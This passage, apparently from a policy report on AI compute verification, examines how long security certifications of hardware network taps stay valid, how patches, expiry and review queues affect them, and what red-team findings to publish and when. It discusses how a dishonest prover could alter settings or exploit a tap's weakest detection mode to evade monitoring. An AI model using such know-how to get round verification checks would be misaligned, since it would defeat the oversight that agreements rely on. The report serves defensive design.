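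## How long a test result stays valid

Even an honest, well-funded laboratory tests one version of a product, in one configuration, with the attack methods it knows at the time. Afterwards the maker patches the product, operators change its settings, and attackers learn new methods. The certificate does not change, so it eventually becomes outdated.

Changed settings are easy to overlook. Patel describes administrators who enable an old encryption option for one customer's outdated equipment, or turn on a troubleshooting setting and never turn it off. Some devices lose part of their certified configuration when they restart. Makers describe that configuration in a separate Common Criteria supplement, so an administrator can run a certified product for years without knowing the supplement exists. If a verifier visits a data centre once a year, a changed setting on a network tap could go unnoticed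 for months, and the prover could plausibly call it a mistake.

A new attack can make a certificate out of date even if the device hasn't changed. Roche's report on the EUCLEAK flaw didn't alter the affected YubiKeys, but it showed that someone could extract their signing keys.

### Patch the device or keep the certificate?

When a maker issues a security patch for a certified product, the operator must either install it and run a version that no laboratory has tested, or refuse it and keep running a version with a known flaw. The maker can apply to extend the certificate to the patched version, but Patel notes that certification schemes process these extensions more slowly than makers must issue patches to keep up with exploits.

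Cloud companies that serve the US government faced a similar choice in 2026, when the FIPS 140-2 certificates for their cryptographic modules were about to lose active status and many replacements were still awaiting approval. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, gave them three options but said it "cannot and will not help" them decide. A company could switch to a module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on its old module, or move to a new module still under review. A company that chose either of the last two had to record that choice as an open vulnerability.

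That is a reasonable position towards a cloud company, which will suffer if it chooses badly. In AI verification, the prover operates the device and may benefit from the flaw. If the rules require the certified version, the prover can lawfully refuse a patch by citing the certificate. If they require the newest version, the prover has reason to fear that an urgent patch contains spyware. An agreement should therefore settle in advance who decides on patches and how long the prover has to examine one.

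### The end of FIPS 140-2

FIPS 140 has clear public rules on expiry. NIST adopted a five-year limit in 2017, and each certificate is now active, historical or revoked. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that agencies may use active modules in new and existing systems and historical FIPS 140-2 modules in existing systems only, but may not use revoked modules. By April 2026 the programme had validated more than 5,000 modules, of which more than 1,000 were active.

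Under NIST's timetable, every FIPS 140-2 certificate still active became historical after 21 September 2026, even if it was less than five years old. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says that agencies can still buy these modules for existing systems. A department could buy another encrypted router to expand an old network, but not to build a new one. NIST set the deadline because the standard had changed, not because of any new finding about a particular product.

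Other rules that refer to a certificate need to allow for these changes of status. The US guidelines for voting machines require cryptography with a "current" FIPS 140 validation, but nobody had defined "current" until June, when the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Decision on Request for Interpretation 2026-01* (2026) established that only active modules count and that a module must be active when the Commission certifies the voting system. The Commission also issued temporary guidance so that the changeover would not delay certification. An export rule that required a "certified" tap would raise the same question, and a company with several thousand chips at stake might take it to court.

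NIST can also end a certificate's active status early when it withdraws approval for an algorithm. NIST's *Archived Notices* describes a case from the end of 2017, when NIST stopped accepting some older methods of encrypting one key with another and moved the affected certificates to the historical list. Until the following June, makers could restore certificates by correcting the documents if the module itself needed no change, but restored certificates kept their original expiry dates. This is a useful precedent for AI verification because a public event triggered the change and everyone could see which products it affected.

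Historical status would be too lenient for a verification tool with a serious flaw. It lets existing systems keep running, which is sensible for an orderly upgrade, but a verifier relies on the taps already in the data centre, and a prover would exploit the flaw in those taps. A scheme for verification tools would need one status for products that are merely old and another for products that can no longer support the claims made for them.

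### How long reviews take

An expiry date does less harm if makers can renew a certificate quickly, but for several years they could not. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the average government wait for a FIPS 140-3 certificate rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 in May 2024, while the wait for FIPS 140-2 stayed close to 400. *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (Gervis, 2025) put the FIPS 140-3 average at 542 days. Gervis has a reason to stress delays, because he heads SafeLogic, which sells ready-certified software to companies that want to avoid the wait. These figures exclude time in the laboratory.

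Daily records for two data-centre products give the minimum time each spent on NIST's list before reaching the final stage in May and June 2026. *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*, from sec-certs, covers a module from an Intel network product. *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*, also from sec-certs, covers a security module for Nitro, the hardware that Amazon builds into its cloud servers.

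| Stage | Intel network module | AWS Nitro security module |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 250 days | 329 days |
| Under review | 50 days | 25 days |
| Laboratory answering comments | 40 days | 9 days |
| Government considering the answers | 1 day | 14 days |
| Total | 341 days | 377 days |

The AWS module spent 301 days as "Review Pending" and 28 as "Pending Review", which appears to be a new name for the same stage. The Intel module spent 73 per cent of its time on the list waiting, and the AWS module spent 87 per cent. Most of the delay was therefore time in a queue, which NIST could shorten without making its reviews less careful.

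The queue seems to have shortened. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 217 modules in the government's process on 10 August, and by 30 November NIST counted 181. Thirteen of the 181 were waiting for review, nine of which had entered that stage within the previous five weeks. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025, one of them for 479 days. NIST says a review can't start until the laboratory has paid a fee, and that the next step may be up to the laboratory or the maker, so the SK hynix delays may have little to do with NIST's workload. Nvidia's Vera module went from the queue to review in about three weeks.

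SafeLogic's own experience also points to shorter waits. Archer (2026) reports in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the company submitted a module on 19 May. The module was under review by 10 August, and by 18 November the government was considering answers to its comments. It reached that stage in about six months, whereas the Intel and AWS modules waited 250 and 329 days before review began.

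The improvement came partly from interim certificates, valid for two years, that NIST issued from June 2024 to modules submitted before 2024. The test laboratory atsec warned in *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024) that these certificates provided less assurance because reviewers had examined the modules less rigorously. The shorter term at least limits how long a buyer has to rely on the lighter review.

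NIST is also automating the process, which NIST (2025) called "heavily manual" and out of step with the speed of industry. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a laboratory's software registers the module, submits test evidence in a standard format and then requests publication. Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and several test laboratories helped develop it. NIST has been building these tools into its live system during 2026, according to its *Executive Summary*. Software can quickly check whether a submission is complete and consistent, which should leave reviewers more time for difficult points, but it doesn't look for unknown flaws.

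Even without a queue, reviews may be too slow for products that change often. The AWS module needed 48 days of review and comments after its wait ended. At that pace, a product with monthly patches would always be at least one version ahead of its certificate. For example, Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 of the Go programming language's cryptographic module was still under review when version 1.26.0 had already passed its algorithm tests.

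### Common Criteria archiving and maintenance

The Common Criteria portal archives a certificate after five years, but the product may stay in use for much longer. To keep a certificate current, the maker can issue a maintenance update, which extends it to a changed version without a full evaluation if the change is minor. The maker explains why the change is minor in a confidential impact analysis report.

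The product that was certified with three publicly known flaws went unrepaired for three years, until one of the 25 maintenance updates that Janovsky and colleagues read. Because the flaws were already public, its certificate was arguably out of date when it was issued. Another update left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to make sure that the feature, which was off by default, stayed off. An office that wants to be secure will probably follow that instruction, but a prover that wants to cheat can turn the feature on, so a scheme for verification tools should not accept a change to the manual as a repair.

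Makers rarely seem to withdraw certificates because of known flaws. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, which suggests that someone ended them early, but only two of the products had a flaw in the public database. This is modest evidence, because the public documents don't give the reasons and the count leaves out smartcards. Still, about 40 per cent of the flaws that became public in certified products did so during the certificate's lifetime. A verifier that relied on the maker to withdraw the certificate could wait a long time.

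### AI and the five-year certificate

A five-year term makes most sense if attackers improve slowly. Kovacs reported that OpenAI's models have already beaten the UK's hardest cyber range, which shows that automated attackers have become much better. But breaking into a simulated network is a different skill from finding new flaws in a certified device, so the result doesn't show how many months shorter a certificate's term should be.

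How long a test result stays valid depends on how quickly attackers improve, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose testing shows that attackers would need an average of 10,000 hours to find a serious flaw in a tap, and that attackers around the world spend 1,000 hours on it in the first year. If that effort stays constant, the chance that nobody finds a flaw in five years is e^(−5,000/10,000), or about 61 per cent. If AI multiplies the effective hours every year, the chance is lower.

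| Yearly growth in effective hours | Total over five years | Chance of no flaw in five years | Time until the chance falls to 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 61% | 5 years |
| Doubling | 31,000 | 5% | 2.5 years |
| Tenfold | 11.1 million | Practically zero | 1.4 years |

If attackers' effort doubles every year, a government that would accept a five-year certificate under constant effort should want one of about two and a half years. The model probably overestimates the danger, since a product has a limited number of flaws and the remaining ones get harder to find. It also doesn't distinguish between types of attack, although AI has sped up attacks on software far more than physical ones. A certificate could therefore have two expiry dates, perhaps one year for the firmware and four for the housing.

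AI also helps makers, who can run the same models on their own code before anyone else does. This should make products safer, but it will also produce more patches, which will make certified versions obsolete sooner. A maker that used to patch twice a year may patch every month. Cryptography could also change suddenly, as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 suggest. A tap with its signing algorithm fixed in the chip can't switch to a new one, so the device's useful life depends on that algorithm.

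### Keeping a result current

A shorter expiry date is the obvious remedy, and it is easy to enforce because nobody has to prove that anything went wrong. But the test dates are fixed regardless of when new attacks appear. If attacks appear at random times, the average delay before the next scheduled test is two and a half years under a five-year term and six months under a one-year term. Annual tests cost five times as much as tests every five years, and most of them may find nothing.

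Money spent on re-testing is more likely to be useful if the re-tests follow named events. These might include a change to the code that signs records, a published attack on a component, a new chip supplier, and the release of an AI model that clearly outperforms those used in the last test. The laboratory would repeat only the affected tests. The weakness is that somebody has to notice the event and report it. EUCC's legal duty to report flaws would help, as would a public list of the components in each certified device, which would let outsiders notice relevant events too.

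Suspending a certificate is the natural response to a serious flaw, but if every data centre under an agreement uses the same model of tap, the verifier loses the taps' evidence from all of them at once. A prover that planned to cheat might welcome that. The agreement should therefore specify a substitute, such as human inspectors on site, and a deadline for the repair. Installing taps of two unrelated designs would also reduce the loss of evidence, but would require a second evaluation.

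Under continuous testing, a small team would attack the current version all year and test each patch as it came out. This approach handles frequent updates best because it leaves no long gap between tests. But a permanent team might get used to the product and stop looking in unfamiliar places, or become friendly with the maker. Replacing half the team each year would limit both problems.

With attestation, a verifier can check whether the installed version is the one tested, provided the laboratory publishes a fingerprint of the firmware and settings it examined. Patel notes that some makers already supply tools that check whether a product is in its certified configuration. Comparing fingerprints would catch changed settings and unannounced patches within minutes, but would not help against a new attack on the tested version or a stolen signing key.

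The table compares rough costs for one model of tap installed in 50 data centres, assuming $300,000 for a full evaluation and $150 an hour for other work.

| Remedy | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year expiry | One full evaluation every five years | $60,000 a year |
| One-year expiry | One full evaluation every year | $300,000 a year |
| Re-testing after events | Four partial tests a year, 200 hours each | $120,000 a year |
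| Continuous testing | Two specialists, 1,800 hours a year each | $540,000 a year |
| Suspension | Four inspectors at each site for two weeks | $2.4 million each time |
| Attestation of the tested version | 1,000 hours of engineering | $150,000 once |

Attestation looks like the best value, but only if the maker includes it from the start. Re-testing after events should come next, with an expiry date of about two years in case everyone misses an event. Continuous testing is expensive for a single product, but would cost only $54 a year per device if 10,000 taps shared a design. Each suspension costs far more than the other remedies, which is a strong reason to pay for tests that make suspensions rarer.

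Makers can lower all these costs through design. Patel advises them to structure updates so that security patches touch the evaluated functions as little as possible, and to state in the manual which kinds of update preserve the certified configuration. For software that changes every week, Patel says a scheme could certify the process that produces each version and test occasional samples, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Certifying a core seems better suited to a tap, because the part that records and signs the traffic can be small and should rarely need to change. Certifying the process would require the verifier to trust the maker's working habits for years, which a rival government is unlikely to do.

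Better data would make it easier to choose between these remedies. Schemes could publish four dates for every flaw in a certified product: when the maker learned of it, when a patch was available, when the certificate covered the patch, and when installed devices were running it. Attestation records could supply the last date automatically. If patches are ready in ten days but certificates take 100 days to cover them, faster review would help most. The money should go to attestation and inspections if certificates cover patches quickly but operators take a year to install them.

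A sponsor could measure how fast a test result ages without waiting for those records. It could take 20 certified products, keep the exact versions that passed, and have a new team attack each one for 200 hours every year with the best current tools. At $150 an hour, this would cost $600,000 a year. The teams would have to be new each year because a returning team would do better simply by knowing the product. If the first year's teams found serious flaws in two of the 20 products and the third year's teams found them in ten, a five-year certificate would be too long. If the number stayed at two or three, the five-year term would be easier to defend, and annual re-testing would be mostly a waste of money.

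## What to publish, and when

A team that re-tests a certified tap after three years needs to know what the previous team tried in order to judge whether the tap has become easier to break. Most certification schemes keep the laboratory's papers confidential, so the team can't find out. This frustrates researchers, but publishing the papers would help a prover that wanted to cheat.

Publication lets outsiders check the tester as well as the product. Researchers found badly configured random-number generators in FIPS-certified products by reading public documents that the official reviewers had already accepted. Publication also warns users to stop relying on a broken device. If makers publish their failures, as Lucid has promised to do, that helps rival makers too.

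The case for keeping attacks secret is stronger for verification tools than for ordinary security products. Someone who reads about an attack on office routers still has to reach a router unnoticed. A prover already has the tap in its own building and may be able to obtain another of the same model. It could then practice a published attack on the second tap, where the verifier wouldn't see the failed attempts, and use it on the installed one only when confident of success.

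A public report can give a device's lowest detection rate, which the verifier needs, without naming the attack behind it. Suppose a tap catches nine kinds of tampering every time and a tenth kind only 30 per cent of the time. A cheater who picks one of the ten at random has a 93 per cent chance of being caught, but a cheater who has read which one is weak has only a 30 per cent chance. A capable prover with a copy of the device may find the weak spot anyway, so withholding the attack mainly hinders less capable cheaters.

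Certification documents already help both attackers and defenders. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the researchers who broke Google's Titan key used public data to find a similar smartcard that was easier to study. Once the attack worked, they spent between half a day and a day searching public certificates for other products that might share the flaw. Either an attacker or a passport office checking its own exposure could have compiled the same list.

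### What Common Criteria keeps confidential

Common Criteria publishes the security target, the certification report and a short report on each maintenance update, but the laboratory's technical report and the maker's impact analysis stay confidential.

| What a verifier might ask | Where the answer is | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the maker claim, and for which version? | Security target | Yes |
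| Did the laboratory agree? | Certification report | Yes, in summary |
| Which attacks did the evaluators try? | Evaluation technical report | No |
| Why did a known flaw not affect the certificate? | Impact analysis report | No |
| Why did the certificate end early? | No public document | No |
| Which certified components are inside? | References scattered through several documents | Partly |

Because the laboratory's work is confidential, a reader can't tell whether it attacked a tap's signing chip for two months or gave up after two days. Confidentiality also makes it hard to bring in a second laboratory. Janovsky and colleagues report that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later re-evaluations, because nobody else can repeat the original work. A scheme that assigned laboratories at random would have to give each new laboratory the previous one's papers or pay it to start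 again.

They recommend publishing the impact analysis with every update. It should list each flaw the maker considered and explain why any flaw was judged to be outside the evaluated part of the product. They also want schemes to give a reason whenever a certificate ends, perhaps through an online status check like the one web browsers use for websites' certificates. Makers already have to watch public databases for flaws in their products, so most of them probably have a list of components that they could publish with little extra work.

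Nearly all of this would be safe to publish for a verification tool, except the impact analysis if installed devices still have the flaw. For the update that relied on the manual to keep a vulnerable feature switched off, the full analysis would presumably identify the feature and so show a dishonest prover which setting to change.

### How word of ROCA reached Estonia

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a flawed product about the flaw first, and the public after an agreed delay. The researchers who found ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's key-generation software, told the company in February 2017. Large users were supposed to hear before the public, either from their card suppliers or through confidential memos circulated under eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identity.

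Janovsky and colleagues examined one of those memos, which an Austrian e-health provider with affected cards issued to all EU members on 20 June. It listed two card products, mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library, and named a company that had integrated the card platform but had not made the chip. Estonia's identity card was a different product, and the memo was not enough to alert the Estonian government. The government learned of the flaw only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use those cards to vote online.

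Janovsky and colleagues later tested whether anyone could have worked out from the certificates that Estonia was affected. The certificates of the two products in the memo refer to two Infineon chip certificates, and both chips could include version 1.02.013 of the company's RSA library. More than a hundred other certificates refer to those chips, but Estonia's is not among them, because its card used a different certified chip with the same library. An analyst who followed the chip references would therefore have wrongly concluded that Estonia was safe. Searching for every chip that contained the library would have led to the Estonian card. The search took an expert's judgement, and Janovsky and colleagues admit that it is easier to find affected products when you know they exist.

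References between certificates are much less common outside smartcards. In their later study of these references, Janovsky and colleagues found that 74 per cent of smartcards refer to at least one other certified product, compared with 31 per cent of all products. Among products unrelated to smartcards, under 3 per cent refer to a certified component that they reuse. A network tap would probably count as unrelated to smartcards, so a search that started from a flawed signing chip might miss every tap that contained it.

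The public notice was imprecise too. The US vulnerability database gave the exact version of the library but at first listed only TPMs, mostly in laptops, although most of Infineon's smartcards had the same flaw. A sentence in June stating that every product with version 1.02.013 of the library was affected would have given Estonia about ten more weeks to prepare. It might also have helped an attacker, since the original researchers had found the flaw just by studying keys the cards produced. But the memo to every member state had already disclosed that the problem was in a library, so the extra risk was small.

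Disclosures about verification tools should state exactly which components and versions a flaw affects, even if the method of attack stays secret. A public list of the components in every certified device would help, because the operators of a tap would not have to rely on its maker to remember what it contains.

### Rights to publish in AI assessments

AI companies have recently had to settle what outside assessors may publish about their models. These agreements are useful precedents for hardware testing because the assessors see secrets that the companies have good reason to protect.

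In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR already had a way of handling redactions. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and publicly assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In both reviews, METR tries to mark which of its conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see.

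This practice would suit a red-team report on a tap. Readers couldn't check the hidden passages, but they would have an outsider's opinion on whether the maker hid them to protect a method of attack or to avoid embarrassment. They would still have to trust the outsider, and a government is unlikely to trust one chosen by its rival.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

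According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI receives the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may state publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It also plans to list the access it requested and any that OpenAI refused. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing for the work, though it covers computing costs.

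Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and treats this right as essential. Such explanations reveal almost none of the company's secrets. For example, a red team testing a network tap could report, without revealing anything about the clock, that the maker withheld the clock's source code. OpenAI has published information about its outside testers' confidentiality terms in *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

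One restriction on Transluce would be a bad precedent. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The equivalent for hardware would be a red team that could attack the firmware running in data centres but publish results only for the version on sale. If those two versions differed, the public report would not cover the firmware in use. Giving the full findings to a board committee is some protection, but the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed. A verifier would want the findings sent to someone outside the maker's company.

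Critics have objected more to the access than to the publishing terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot described in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. Limited access also weakens the publishing terms, because a generous right to publish is of little use to an assessor who has seen nothing important.

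### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both in detail and reports that neither affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published AI-found results on lattice cryptography, part of the mathematics behind NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Goldwasser judged that the new attack would need astronomical resources to threaten deployed systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

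Anthropic disclosed far less about another set of findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

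The companies say in their defence that early discovery gives defenders time to act. In this case users can act without knowing the details, because the remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards regardless of which older algorithm is weak. Both companies now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Goldwasser supports caution about disclosure when people need time to assess and repair deployed systems, but distinguishes this from slowing the research, which would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

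In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues against this degree of secrecy. NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms, and the experts who know the details have, as Soghoian understands it, promised not to talk, so others guessed. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, whom the government or the companies had briefed, advised people to assume that both main families of web encryption were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The maintainer of a well-known cryptographic library looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the problem might be in one widely used type. Soghoian fears the uncertainty will lead to rushed upgrades that cost more than planned ones and take important systems offline.

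Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged while cybersecurity stocks soared. The companies and the government then issued coordinated statements to calm people, which suggests they too thought the first announcements had gone badly.

Withholding the methods makes sense, since publishing them would immediately help attackers and few users could act on them. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker, because the official guidance had already given outsiders grounds for a guess. Reasonable people can disagree, though, since a name would still help an attacker with a capable AI model focus on the right target. Withholding the dates is the hardest to defend. They would probably be of little use to an attacker, but without them nobody outside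 the government can tell whether it had the information for two weeks or six months before it warned the public.

Someone who finds an attack can sometimes prove that it works without publishing it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete break of a signature scheme is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it signs a message of their choice. Subtler results need experts to check them, even when they come with a computer-checked proof. A red team could likewise defeat a tap in front of witnesses from both sides and keep its method secret. The witnesses would learn that the tap was unreliable, which is what the verifier most needs to know.

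### A layered rule

These cases suggest a rule with different dates for different kinds of information.

| Information | When the public sees it | Who has it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, funding, the testers' hours and access, verdict, lowest detection rate | With the verdict, in every case | Nobody needs it earlier |
| The flaw, the affected versions and the claims that no longer hold | After the repair or a fixed delay, whichever comes first | The maker, the certifying body and every verifier |
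| The method of attack | Only once no vulnerable device is in use | Technical teams from both parties |

Publishing the top row should be uncontroversial. A cheater learns little about how to defeat the tap from knowing that six specialists worked for 4,000 hours, and a verifier can't interpret the verdict without that information. The scope may reveal what nobody tested, but security targets published under Common Criteria already include it. Testers should have to publish this information after a failure as well as a success, or makers will cancel the projects that go badly and advertise the rest.

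The delay in the middle row needs a firm end. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, sets no strict timeline. It allows publication if the vendor agrees or if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, among other circumstances. Neither condition would work well for a tap. The vendor may have a reason to refuse, because its customers may include the prover, and a prover that successfully exploits the flaw leaves the verifier with no evidence of it. The policy also lets OpenAI inform public cybersecurity bodies without the vendor's consent. A scheme for verification tools should give testers the same right to inform verifiers.

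Some information will leak during the delay under any disclosure rule. If the certifying body suspends a certificate or tells inspectors to check a particular part, a prover will know roughly where to look, as readers of the NSA's guidance did. The verifier should have its substitute checks ready before it announces anything.

Sharing the method with "both parties" is difficult because one of them is the prover. If two rival states that check each other receive the details on the same day, neither gains an advantage, and each knows what signs of cheating to look for. Under an export licence, the government only checks and the company only complies, so the company should receive the repair first and the method later, if at all. The company still needs some protection against a government that invents a flaw to demand new equipment, which a demonstration before neutral witnesses would provide.

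A tester can also publish a digital fingerprint of the complete report on the day it is finished, as security researchers sometimes do. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but once the report is published, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed the report since.

### Flaws that nobody can repair

Coordinated disclosure delays publication to give the maker time to repair the flaw, but a hardware flaw may never be repaired. Owners of older YubiKeys can't update them to remove the EUCLEAK flaw, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. If red teams waited for a repair in such cases, they would never publish, so they have to publish when the fixed delay ends. The delay then serves to give users time to replace the device.

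If 50 data centres use the flawed tap and crews can refit five centres a month, replacement takes ten months. The verifier could post four inspectors at each site until its new taps arrive. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for such work, this would cost about $29 million. To avoid that cost, a verifier might prefer to keep quiet and hope that the prover doesn't notice the flaw.

Secrecy becomes less reliable with time. If the prover has a 3 per cent chance each month of finding the flaw independently, the risk is about 9 per cent over three months and 26 per cent over ten. The true rate is unknown and probably rising as AI models get better at this work. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within a few months of each other. They don't state whether the weaknesses were the same, but if they were, a third organisation may soon find them too.

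A sensible rule for unrepairable hardware would be to inform verifiers immediately, replace the taps at the most important sites first, and publish the flaw at the end of a fixed period even if some old taps remain. Verifiers would stop relying on those taps once they heard of the flaw, so publication would do them little further harm. The method of attack could stay confidential until the last flawed tap was replaced. An agreement could reduce the harm by requiring a stock of spare taps of a second design, so that crews could start refitting at once.

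### When a government finds the flaw

No publication rule can force an intelligence agency to disclose a flaw that nobody else knows it has found. The United States uses an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Soghoian argues that this process is biased, and that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies reported.

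The NSA may soon see more findings before anyone else. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the agency is considering sweeping limits on such research by AI companies. Soghoian, citing Reuters, says that the NSA has already shut down the companies' cryptography research and that its proposed rules for future work include security clearances and a "first look" at findings. The NSA also manages NIAP, the US Common Criteria scheme, so an American tap maker that reported a flaw to its certifying authority would be reporting it to an intelligence agency.

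If an American maker found a flaw in a tap installed in both American and Chinese data centres and told Washington first, as may be prudent for ordinary software, Washington would know how to cheat before Beijing did. A Chinese maker that told Beijing first would give Beijing the same advantage. The two governments could agree that makers, laboratories and joint test teams must notify both of them on the same day. Each could partly check compliance by sending the laboratories devices with planted flaws and seeing when the notices arrived.

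That would leave only the flaws that a government's own staff find in private. A state that uses the tap to verify the other side has some reason to report these flaws, but may not want to reveal how good its attackers are. It could pass a flaw to an accredited laboratory, which would confirm it and report it without naming the source. The other side would get a safer tap and learn less about who had broken it.
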